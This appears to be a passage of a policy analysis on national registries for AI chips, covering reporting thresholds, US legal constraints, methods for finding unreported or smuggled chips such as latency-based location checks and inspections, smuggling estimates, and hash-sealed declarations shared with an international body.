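The 16-chip figure comes from a proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The treaty would also require every larger cluster to move into a monitored building. A law that only requires owners to file a form could probably set a higher threshold, even if that left more clusters unreported.

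The threshold also determines how many people the national authority must deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts (roughly 100 H100-equivalents). Many of these contain few or no AI chips, but someone would have to find out which ones.

#### Choosing the unit

A reporting threshold based on electricity could use a building's existing meter, but it would miss gains in chip efficiency and bring in buildings full of ordinary servers. Koopmanschap and Barten put 1,000 H100-equivalents at about 1 megawatt, including the equipment around the chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so replacing a site's H100s with B200s, which draw about 1,000 watts each, would raise its computing power by around 60% without using any more electricity.

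TPP avoids both problems and lets officials add up the performance of different chips. A reporting law could take the 12 million TPP figure from the American licensing rule and apply it to the combined total of all the chips an owner holds.

CNAS's proposed threshold of 100 "items" is ambiguous. The proposal refers to an export category, 4A090, that covers computers and electronic assemblies containing controlled chips. An item could therefore be one card or a server with eight H100s, so the threshold, measured in chips, could differ eightfold depending on how the seller packages the goods.

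Another weakness of thresholds on movements is that the count restarts each period. A company could receive 100 items every three months without reporting and have 2,000 after five years. The exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), applied per calendar year, so a buyer could have built up about 8,500 H100s over the same five years. A threshold for owners should therefore apply to what they currently hold.

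Sellers may not need a threshold, since they already write an invoice for each sale. For owners, a threshold of about 100 H100-equivalents seems reasonable. That was about $3 million of hardware at 2025 prices, enough to leave out hobbyists and many university laboratories. Training spread over many sites and mixed hardware weakens any threshold, so drafters should at least make the number easy to change. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the cluster-size threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the member states' council approved it.

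#### Adding up affiliated companies

Suppose a group has 20 subsidiaries, each with 700 H100s. Each subsidiary holds about 11 million TPP, just below a reporting threshold of 12 million. If the law applies the threshold to each company separately, none has to report. Together they have 14,000 H100s and about 222 million TPP, more than 18 times the threshold.

Registering a company is cheap, so a group could avoid reporting by splitting its chips among many companies. Hiding 14,000 H100s would take 19 companies under a 12 million TPP threshold and 875 under a 16-chip threshold. A low threshold therefore gives some protection against splitting, but adding up the chips held by all companies with the same ultimate parent is much better.

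That rule needs a precise definition of control. According to National Law Review, the American trigger depends only on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader group that includes companies owned or controlled by individuals in China or another listed country. A company owned by a Chinese investor through a Singaporean parent might fall under only the second description.

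Joint ventures are easier to handle if the registry lists individual chips. Two parents that each own half of a 1,000-chip company can both count all 1,000 towards their thresholds, and the serial numbers will prevent double counting in the national total. Groups that hold chips in several countries are harder to handle. A group with 700 H100s in each of ten countries would be below a 12 million TPP threshold in all of them. Each country could close this gap by applying the threshold to the group's worldwide holdings but requiring reports only on the chips in its own territory.

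### Chips already sold

For a new chip, the law can require the seller to open a record before delivery, when everyone involved knows what the chip is and where it is going. An older chip may have passed through several resellers, some of which have since closed, and its owner may have no invoice or may have reason to withhold it.

Tracing an AI chip to the company that owns it is much easier than tracing it to an address. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Unidentified Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million. In a separate search, which covered only large data centres, Epoch located buildings that housed 15% of the total.

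Chips sold before the law become a slightly smaller problem over time, because they make up a smaller share of the total. If sales doubled every year, they would be half of all chips ever sold one year after the law, and a quarter after two. But growing sales would not reduce the number of chips already hidden, so a hidden stock of 5,000 would stay the same size.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and distributors. They rate this as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. The authority could use the records to identify buyers and write to them before the registration deadline. However, the records contain little information about what happened to the chips after the last recorded sale.

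The main text of the treaty gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Its appendix instead sets deadlines by cluster size: the first day for clusters of 10,000 or more, day 10 for 1,000, day 100 for 100, and the second year for 16. The two timetables conflict, and the one in the appendix seems more realistic. Large owners know what they have, and the authority usually knows who they are, but a small company that bought 20 used chips at an auction may not hear about the law for months.

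Owners of smuggled chips who register by the deadline would in effect be confessing. CNAS's median estimate, which is very uncertain, is that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. An amnesty would let owners of smuggled chips register them without punishment, but it would reward people who broke the rules and might encourage others to wait for the next amnesty.

An amnesty also covers only the laws of the country that grants it. The Chinese owner of smuggled H100s is probably more worried about American sanctions than about Chinese prosecutors. A Chinese amnesty would do little to reassure such an owner if the US government might later see the records, so the international agreement would have to restrict how other states use them.

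Paying owners to comply might work where threats do not. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who move them into monitored buildings, and they rate such programmes as most useful for clusters of about 16 to 100 chips. Under their proposal, governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody secretly repairs them.

These methods work fairly well together. The authority could start with the sales records, set a short deadline for the large buyers it finds there, and give small owners a longer deadline with a single, clearly final amnesty. Without the sales records, owners of hidden chips would have little reason to expect to be caught, and probably few would come forward.

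### What the law can compel

An American agency can demand reports only if Congress has given it the power. BIS relies mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, section 1753 of which authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers (Federal Register, 2025). A company that buys chips in California and runs them in Texas does none of these things. CNAS limited its proposal to transactions with a foreign element and says BIS could adopt it under existing powers, as BIS did with a similar reporting rule for thermal-imaging cameras.

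Convergence Analysis was more doubtful about transfers between two foreign companies. It found no precedent for requiring such companies to report to Washington, and thought BIS would have to drastically expand its rules on foreign-made products, which would annoy American allies. CNAS seems to have the stronger legal argument, because the Act already covers reexports from one foreign country to another. But in practice, a reseller in Jakarta would comply mainly because it feared losing its supply of chips.

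For chips that stay in the United States, the government would need a different legal basis, such as the Defense Production Act, which it used in 2023 to require reports on computing clusters. Convergence Analysis thought an executive order could create a registry, but that Congress would have to fund it. A new statute would take longer to pass than an executive order would to issue, but it would be much harder to undo.

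#### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, and it has blocked a prosecution under a registration law before. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), prosecutors had charged a man with possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment gave him a complete defence, because the duty to register fell mainly on people who had obtained their weapons illegally, and registering would have meant confessing.

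Congress fixed the law within the year by moving the duty to register onto makers, importers and sellers, and by barring prosecutors from using the information to prove earlier offences. The Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). A chip law could copy both changes, the second of which is similar to the amnesty described above.

A general chip law would be easier to defend in court than the old gun law, because most owners of AI chips have done nothing wrong. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and identify themselves, and the main opinion stressed that this duty applied to the public at large. A form that asked only about illegally imported chips would look much more like the gun law in *Haynes*.

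Companies cannot use this defence, because the Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the privilege belongs to people and not to corporations. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee, though prosecutors may not use the act of handing them over as evidence against the employee personally. The privilege would therefore matter mostly at low thresholds, since a few individuals might own 20 H100s in their own name but hardly any own 750.

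#### Inspections

The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches protect businesses as well as people. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. They could get one without evidence that the owner had broken the law if they showed that they had chosen the site under a neutral general plan. A chip authority that picked sites at random, or visited every large site in turn, should be able to meet that standard.

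The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to include hotels, so drafters should not count on it including data centres. It also struck down a rule that let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot, because the owner had no chance to challenge the demand before a neutral official first. A chip law should give owners that chance before punishing them for refusing to show an inspector their records.

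European Union law gives companies slightly more protection against incriminating themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission could make a company supply facts and documents but not admit to an infringement. If courts applied the same principle to chips, a regulator could make a company state how many H100s it keeps at an address, but not whether it imported them illegally.

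## Finding owners who do not report

Once sellers and owners both report their chips, a national authority can look for missing chips by comparing the reports. Every chip that a seller reports should also appear in some owner's report. If one doesn't, the authority has its serial number and the name of the last known buyer. But this only works for chips that someone has reported, so the authority also needs evidence from customs officers, power companies, inspectors, informants and perhaps the chips themselves.

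### Comparing sales with holdings

Suppose sellers report 50,000 chips in a year, and owners report installing 46,500. The authority asks about the other 3,500 and gets the answers in this table.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold, from sellers' reports | 50,000 |
| Installed, from owners' reports | 46,500 |
| In storage | 2,000 |
| Lawfully exported | 900 |
| Destroyed | 200 |
| Left to explain | 400 |

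The last 400 are 0.8% of the year's sales and worth about $12 million at 2025 prices.

The authority should compare serial numbers as well as totals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the 46,500 included 300 chips that no seller had reported, perhaps bought second-hand abroad, then 700 of the sold chips would be missing, but comparing the totals would still show only 400 missing.

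Next, the authority sorts the 400 chips by last recorded buyer. Perhaps 150 shipped in the last two weeks of the year and are still in transit. Another 90 belong to small buyers below the reporting threshold. The other 160 are in 20 servers, with eight chips each, bought in March by a company that has never filed anything. The authority writes to the company and sets a deadline for a reply. If the company has resold the servers, it must name the buyer, and the authority writes to that buyer too. If nobody answers, inspectors visit the delivery address, with a warrant if necessary, while customs officers and repair centres watch for the serial numbers.

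The other 3,100 chips also need checking, since the authority has so far relied on the owners' own reports. Exports are the easiest to check because the owner should have filed customs papers. For destroyed chips, the authority can compare the number reported with normal failure rates. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. Two hundred destroyed chips out of 50,000 is 0.4%, which looks normal. A company that scrapped 3% would be at nearly seven times the rate in the study and would warrant a visit, although data from a single centre is weak evidence of a national norm.

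Storage is the most worrying explanation because chips in boxes use no electricity and cannot answer a signal, so someone has to open the boxes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him on the company's attempt to check shipments to one customer, Megaspeed: "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". A reporting law could require owners to install stored chips within, say, 90 days or show them to an inspector.

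#### Tracing a chip back to its seller

Matching also works in reverse, starting from a chip that turns up somewhere unexpected. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 rack, which holds 72 of the company's Blackwell chips, in loan documents from a data centre in Shanghai. Sending such a rack to China without an American licence is illegal. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it, and Bloomberg traced it no further.

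With a registry, an official could have looked up the first buyer in a minute. The case also suggests that loan records can be useful evidence, which a chip authority could easily overlook. The Shanghai company had good reason to describe its hardware accurately to the bank, because it was offering the hardware as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. An authority with access to loan and insurance records could compare them with what owners tell the government.

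### Customs records and electricity

Customs officers usually record an international shipment twice, once when it leaves one country and once when it arrives in the other. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a comparison for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, so investigators can use such a gap to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

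Single customs entries can be more revealing. The Straits Times describes an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The customs form listed the goods as "storage chassis", the metal frames for storage servers, but gave the product code for computing servers. The price was $264,108 per unit, far too much for a frame and about right for a server full of Nvidia chips. Software could flag such mismatches automatically. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, combined trade data with Chinese government and company records to identify three likely routes for restricted chips, including direct buying by universities and research institutions.

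Electricity is much weaker evidence of how many chips a site has, because the same power could be running older chips, newer ones or ordinary servers. The 400 missing chips in the example would use about 0.4 megawatts including cooling, too little to notice in the power bill of a 100-megawatt site.

Power figures are more useful when combined with other information. The plans for the Shanghai site gave both its intended computing power and its energy supply, and Bloomberg concluded that it would be extremely difficult to get that much computing from that much electricity with Chinese chips. This gives an inspector good reason to ask which chips are there, though it doesn't show how many there are.

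### Visits and cheaper substitutes

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the United States could have working within about a year. They wrote about exported chips, but a national authority could use most of the same methods at home, where it can also rely on its own police and courts. The table gives their ratings for the methods that check a chip's location.

| Check | What the authority does | Rated effectiveness | Main limit |
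|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and delivery records | Low | Papers can be false, and the trail often ends at a foreign reseller |
| On-site inspection | Reads serial numbers and tests the equipment | High | Slow and expensive |
| Remote cameras | Watches over a secure link | Medium | Video can be fake |
| Video walkthrough | Directs staff who carry a camera around the site | Medium | As above |
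| Return request | Tells the owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours | High | Needs a registry, secure storage and trained staff |
| Reply delay | Times a signed answer from the chip | High | Works only for chips that are running and connected |

In a return request, the least familiar of these methods, the authority picks serial numbers at random from its registry, and the owner has a day or two to ship those chips to an official address. A chip that has left the country would probably arrive late or not at all. Data centres already replace failed chips, so a few extra removals a year should not disturb them much, and the authority could lend replacements. A domestic authority could have the chips sent to any of its offices, but exported chips would have to go to an American embassy or consulate.

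On-site inspection is the strongest of the familiar methods, but a recent criminal case shows why inspectors should not rely on serial numbers alone. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown dummy servers with copied labels, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of company representatives beforehand, examine labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. A better check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key, though this takes longer.

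Inspectors also need a list of the chips a site should hold, but BIS's records mostly cover past shipments rather than current stock. Only foreign data centres in one approval programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Without a list, an inspector could still notice that a building is far too small for the chips supposedly sent there, but would be unlikely to notice that 160 chips were missing.

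### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

A chip on a network can help to show where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has four steps.

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key and that nobody recorded it earlier.
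4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. The formula is *d* ≤ *ct*/2, where *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of light and *t* the time between question and answer.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. But it might be in Singapore or on Sumatra, so the test rules out China without proving that the chip is in Malaysia. More landmark servers would narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

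The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign. An authority should still calculate the limit using the speed of light, so that it holds for all networks, including the faster ones.

A slow reply does little to narrow down a chip's location. After 40 milliseconds the circle around Kuala Lumpur has a radius of 6,000 kilometres and includes nearly all of China, India and Japan. The reply might be slow because the network is busy or because someone delayed it deliberately. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan 2025) points out that an implausibly wide range of possible locations could be a warning sign. According to the same article, satellite positioning is a poor alternative because people can fake the signals, which often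 don't get through a data centre's walls.

#### What could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the new chip software would cost under $1 million, and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is cheap compared with sending inspectors abroad. Developers have built a rudimentary version of the software for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Huang told the senators that Nvidia has introduced a technology called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. But Nvidia describes its fleet-management software as opt-in, and smugglers are unlikely to opt in. The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory for exported chips.

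The most useful result for a national authority might be a list of chips that don't respond. If manufacturers supplied the identity of every chip they had sold, the authority could try to contact all 50,000 in the example. The 46,500 installed chips should respond from roughly the right places, and a response from any of the missing 400 would reveal that chip's approximate location. A failure to respond would be ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, in a box, or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for good security reasons, but inspectors would have fewer chips to check.

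#### Whether a foreign body could use the same signals

If the state runs the landmark servers, its report that all its chips replied from inside its borders gives an international body only another statement from the state. Avellar and Grunewald note that whoever controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements. To rely on the signals, the body would need to run its own landmark servers, some of them in or near the country, and see the original timings rather than a summary.

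The body would also need a list of chip identities directly from the manufacturers, because otherwise the state could decide which chips took part. It would have to inspect some chips in person to check that they still contained their keys and that nobody had altered the software. Mulligan quotes a specialist who says that removing a key from an Nvidia chip would be very difficult, but a government has more money and better laboratories than a smuggler.

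The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. China would have little reason to trust servers run by Nvidia, and the United States would have as little reason to trust servers run by Huawei. Each manufacturer would have to open its system to a neutral operator, and states would have to let outside signals reach their chips. Military laboratories would probably refuse. Even if everyone agreed, the method would miss chips whose identities the body had never received.

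### Informants and penalties

Hiding a few thousand chips takes many people, including technicians, drivers, accountants and landlords, and any of them could report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House. The bill would pay people who report illegal exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and that employers could not punish staff for lawful reports. CNAS recommended a similar programme in 2025, modelled on one for securities fraud that had helped the US government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

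A reward set as a share of the fine is large only if the fine is large. Suppose a company conceals the 400 chips, worth $12 million. If the maximum fine were $10,000, as it was for the American cluster reports of 2023, the informant would get at most $3,000, which is little reason to risk a career. If the fine were 10% of the chips' value, or $1.2 million, the informant would get between $120,000 and $360,000.

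Fines set as a share of the chips' value also make more sense as a deterrent. A fine of $10,000 comes to $25 per chip in this example. With a fine of $1.2 million and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the company would lose $120,000 on average by not reporting, and would save a few days of an employee's time. If the company's only motive is to avoid paperwork, a fine of this size is probably enough.

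Smugglers have much more to gain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that restricted chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, although CNAS reported smaller mark-ups. If smugglers had a one-in-four chance of being fined twice the value of a deal, the fine would average half the deal's value. That would roughly cancel the profit at the lower mark-up but not at the higher one. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, as long as the smuggler lives somewhere American prosecutors can reach.

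### How many chips have got past export controls

The best evidence on how well a government can track AI chips comes from the American attempt to keep them out of China, and its record is poor. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was still saying that there was no evidence of any diversion (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). At a hearing in December 2026 he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

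Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averaged two calculations to get these figures.

The calculation from the export side starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered cases. It assumes that about a quarter of the diverted computing power has been discovered, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

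The calculation from the Chinese side multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The result is about 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | To mid-2025 | 25,000 chips | Not given |
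| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The officials' figure, from RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), is far below the rest, and they did not explain how they reached it. The other three roughly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese side from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

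Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations, and courts have not yet decided either. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that defendants diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Large-scale smuggling has almost certainly happened, but nobody knows the total to within a factor of two.

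#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors.

The subtraction is the same as in the opening example, but nobody has published the middle rows of the table. The 50,000 missing processors might be in boxes, in transit, at sites that Nvidia did not visit, or in China. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them.

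Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to count its processors, but it did not disclose how many it owned. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysian officials had spent months investigating without determining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had sent hardware abroad. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that it had. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

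The American inquiry began in 2024. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, Nvidia stopped approving sales to Megaspeed in June, and BIS agents then visited the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but its joint statement with the Commerce Department in November 2026 announced no charges, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

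Large shipments to Speedmatrix reportedly continued for eight months after Nvidia's own ban on sales to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports Nvidia's reply that the Commerce Department had given permission. It is still unclear what happened to the missing processors, and several governments have investigated for two years without producing a public count of the processors Megaspeed owns. A reporting law would have required Megaspeed to supply that count every quarter, and inspectors could have started checking it on the first day.

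#### The enforcers

When CNAS examined BIS in June 2025, the agency had an annual budget of $191 million and six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. CNAS estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spent on enforcement in a year. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave BIS with less than it needs, so they want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking.

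GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by Congress's audit office, lists six other departments that help BIS with the chip rules, including Justice and Homeland Security. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments restrict what American investigators can do inside China, where most of the missing chips are thought to be.

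### Would a reporting law fail in the same way?

Owners would probably break a reporting law less often than buyers break export bans, because most owners would have much less reason to. An export ban stops buyers from getting chips they badly want, while an owner who reports chips under a reporting law keeps them. A bank in Frankfurt with 2,000 H100s would gain almost nothing by hiding them, and its auditors would object if it tried. Most missing reports would probably come from owners who were disorganised or had never heard of the law, and reminders would get many of them to report.

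A national authority can also do things at home that BIS cannot do in China, such as obtaining a warrant, questioning a landlord or seizing a server. Some of BIS's difficulties come from having no registry. It has had to reconstruct the ownership of chips from old invoices and tip-offs, work that routine reports are supposed to make unnecessary.

So a smuggling rate is a poor forecast of non-reporting. It is also unclear which rate to use, since Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

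Some of the lessons do apply to domestic reporting. Chips pass through several resellers, and the manufacturer often loses track of them, as Huang conceded when he blamed "our customers' customers' customer". This would also be true of domestic sales. Owners of chips that are already illegal would still have their current reasons to hide, and they might hold a large share of the computing power that the authority most wants to find.

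Owners would also have more reason to hide chips if reporting them led to restrictions. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, with monitored buildings and limits on training, an unreported chip would be worth more than a reported one, and a black market could develop within the country as well as across its borders. The authority would need an accurate registry before such restrictions began, while most owners still had no reason to lie. It would also have to be willing to look for missing chips, and a government that tolerates evasion may not be.

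## Passing national records to an international body without exposing secrets

A state with a good registry could give an international body anything from a single number to the whole registry. Sharing more lets the body check more, but it also increases what a spy in the body's offices could steal. States can reduce this risk by handing over records that the body cannot read yet, and by covering sensitive items when inspectors visit.

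### Totals, sites or serial numbers

A state with 100,000 chips at four sites could, at a minimum, declare national totals, such as 70,000 H100s and 30,000 B200s. The international body could compare these with the shipments that manufacturers and other governments report. If they reported 130,000 chips, the state would have to explain the other 30,000. But the body would have no addresses to visit, and a false total that matched the shipping records would pass this check.

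If inspectors have a total for each site, they can check it by counting the chips there, but they might count the same chips twice. A state that had secretly removed 2,000 chips from one site could replace them with chips from a site inspectors had already visited, and both counts would match the reported totals.

Serial numbers prevent this trick. They also let the body compare the list with manufacturers' records, notice when two countries declare the same chip, and trace a chip that turns up in the wrong place. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require serial numbers to be listed wherever chips have them. Baker outlines a similar declaration that would also cover chipmaking machines.

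Countries could also share locations that are more specific than national totals but less specific than addresses. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips able to report their own location might reveal only the general area, which could be enough to show that a chip is still in the country.

Leaving owners' names off a list of serial numbers does not fully hide who they are, because the manufacturer usually knows who first bought each chip. Anyone with both the list and the manufacturer's sales records could identify many of the owners.

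### What states and companies would give away

Companies would worry that the records could reveal their customers and plans. A cloud company's long leases identify its best customers. If an AI developer's entry rose from 20,000 chips to 60,000 in one quarter, a rival could guess that it was preparing a much larger training run.

Even totals can be revealing. According to an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, patterns in chip availability and breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with power use, hiring and satellite images, such data might also reveal a developer's schedule. The article adds that a state has to consider what an adversary could learn from the stored data years later, with better AI tools.

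Governments would worry that a list of sites with the number of chips at each could be used to pick targets for bombing or sabotage, since the counts show which sites matter most. This worry is reasonable, because Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips into declared buildings is that other states could disable the chips more easily if a country kept violating the treaty.

Military and intelligence computing is even more sensitive. A rival that knew how many chips were in an intelligence agency's data centre could estimate how much data the agency can process, and with a full inventory it could judge how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. Some governments would want to leave such sites out altogether.

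The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The drafters expect both countries to insist on doing their own analysis. A Dutch cloud company might still object to its records going to two governments whose companies compete with it.

### Whether states have accepted worse

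Baker argues that preparation could make these fears manageable, because states have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker calls a difficulty "manageable" if at least one nuclear agreement faced a similar or greater one and still worked.

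This argument works well for large commercial data centres, whose addresses are hardly secret. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Baker also cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970, although the IAEA was judging its own record.

The missile bases are a weaker precedent than they look. Each side had already been tracking the other's missiles by satellite, so the declarations probably gave away less than a first disclosure would have. Baker also notes that START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, let either side suspend nearly all the checks in a crisis while it dispersed its forces. The other side's list of locations could then be out of date when it mattered most. Countries could not protect data centres this way, because they cannot be moved quickly.

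A state can't take back a disclosure if relations get worse. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty during its invasion of Ukraine, but the United States kept what it had already learned.

Baker's precedents are also all agreements that states reached. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, the inspections would have provided reassurance but also opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Glaser and Philippe (2017) noted in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that most states were still reluctant to declare their warheads.

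States would probably agree to declare large commercial data centres, especially if the United States and China declared theirs. According to Baker, nuclear-armed states eased other countries' fears of a commercial disadvantage by accepting inspections of their own civil nuclear plants. But states that fear an attack and owners of military sites are likely to want more than a promise of confidentiality.

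### Sealing the records

The United States has asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear sites. North Korea, an extreme case of a state that fears attack, could reasonably see this as a list of targets. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) propose that the state commit itself to a complete declaration at the start but reveal it one piece at a time.

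The method uses a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, to create a seal. The same text always produces the same seal, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same seal.

Here is how it could work for the four sites. The seals are invented, and real ones are usually 64 characters or longer.

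| Site | Record the state keeps secret | Seal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds, 40,000 chips | a41c |
| 2 | Cardiff, 30,000 chips | 09e7 |
| 3 | Derby, 20,000 chips | d2b8 |
| 4 | Perth, 10,000 chips | 63f5 |

1. The state adds a long random number to each record and hashes the result, which gives the four seals.
2. It joins the seals of Sites 1 and 2 and hashes them together, which gives 5d90. It does the same for Sites 3 and 4, which gives c817.
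3. It joins 5d90 and c817 and hashes them to get a top seal, 1be2. It gives only this top seal to the international body.
4. Months later, the body and the state agree to open the record for Site 4. The state hands over that record with its random number, the seal of Site 3 (d2b8) and the joint seal of Sites 1 and 2 (5d90).
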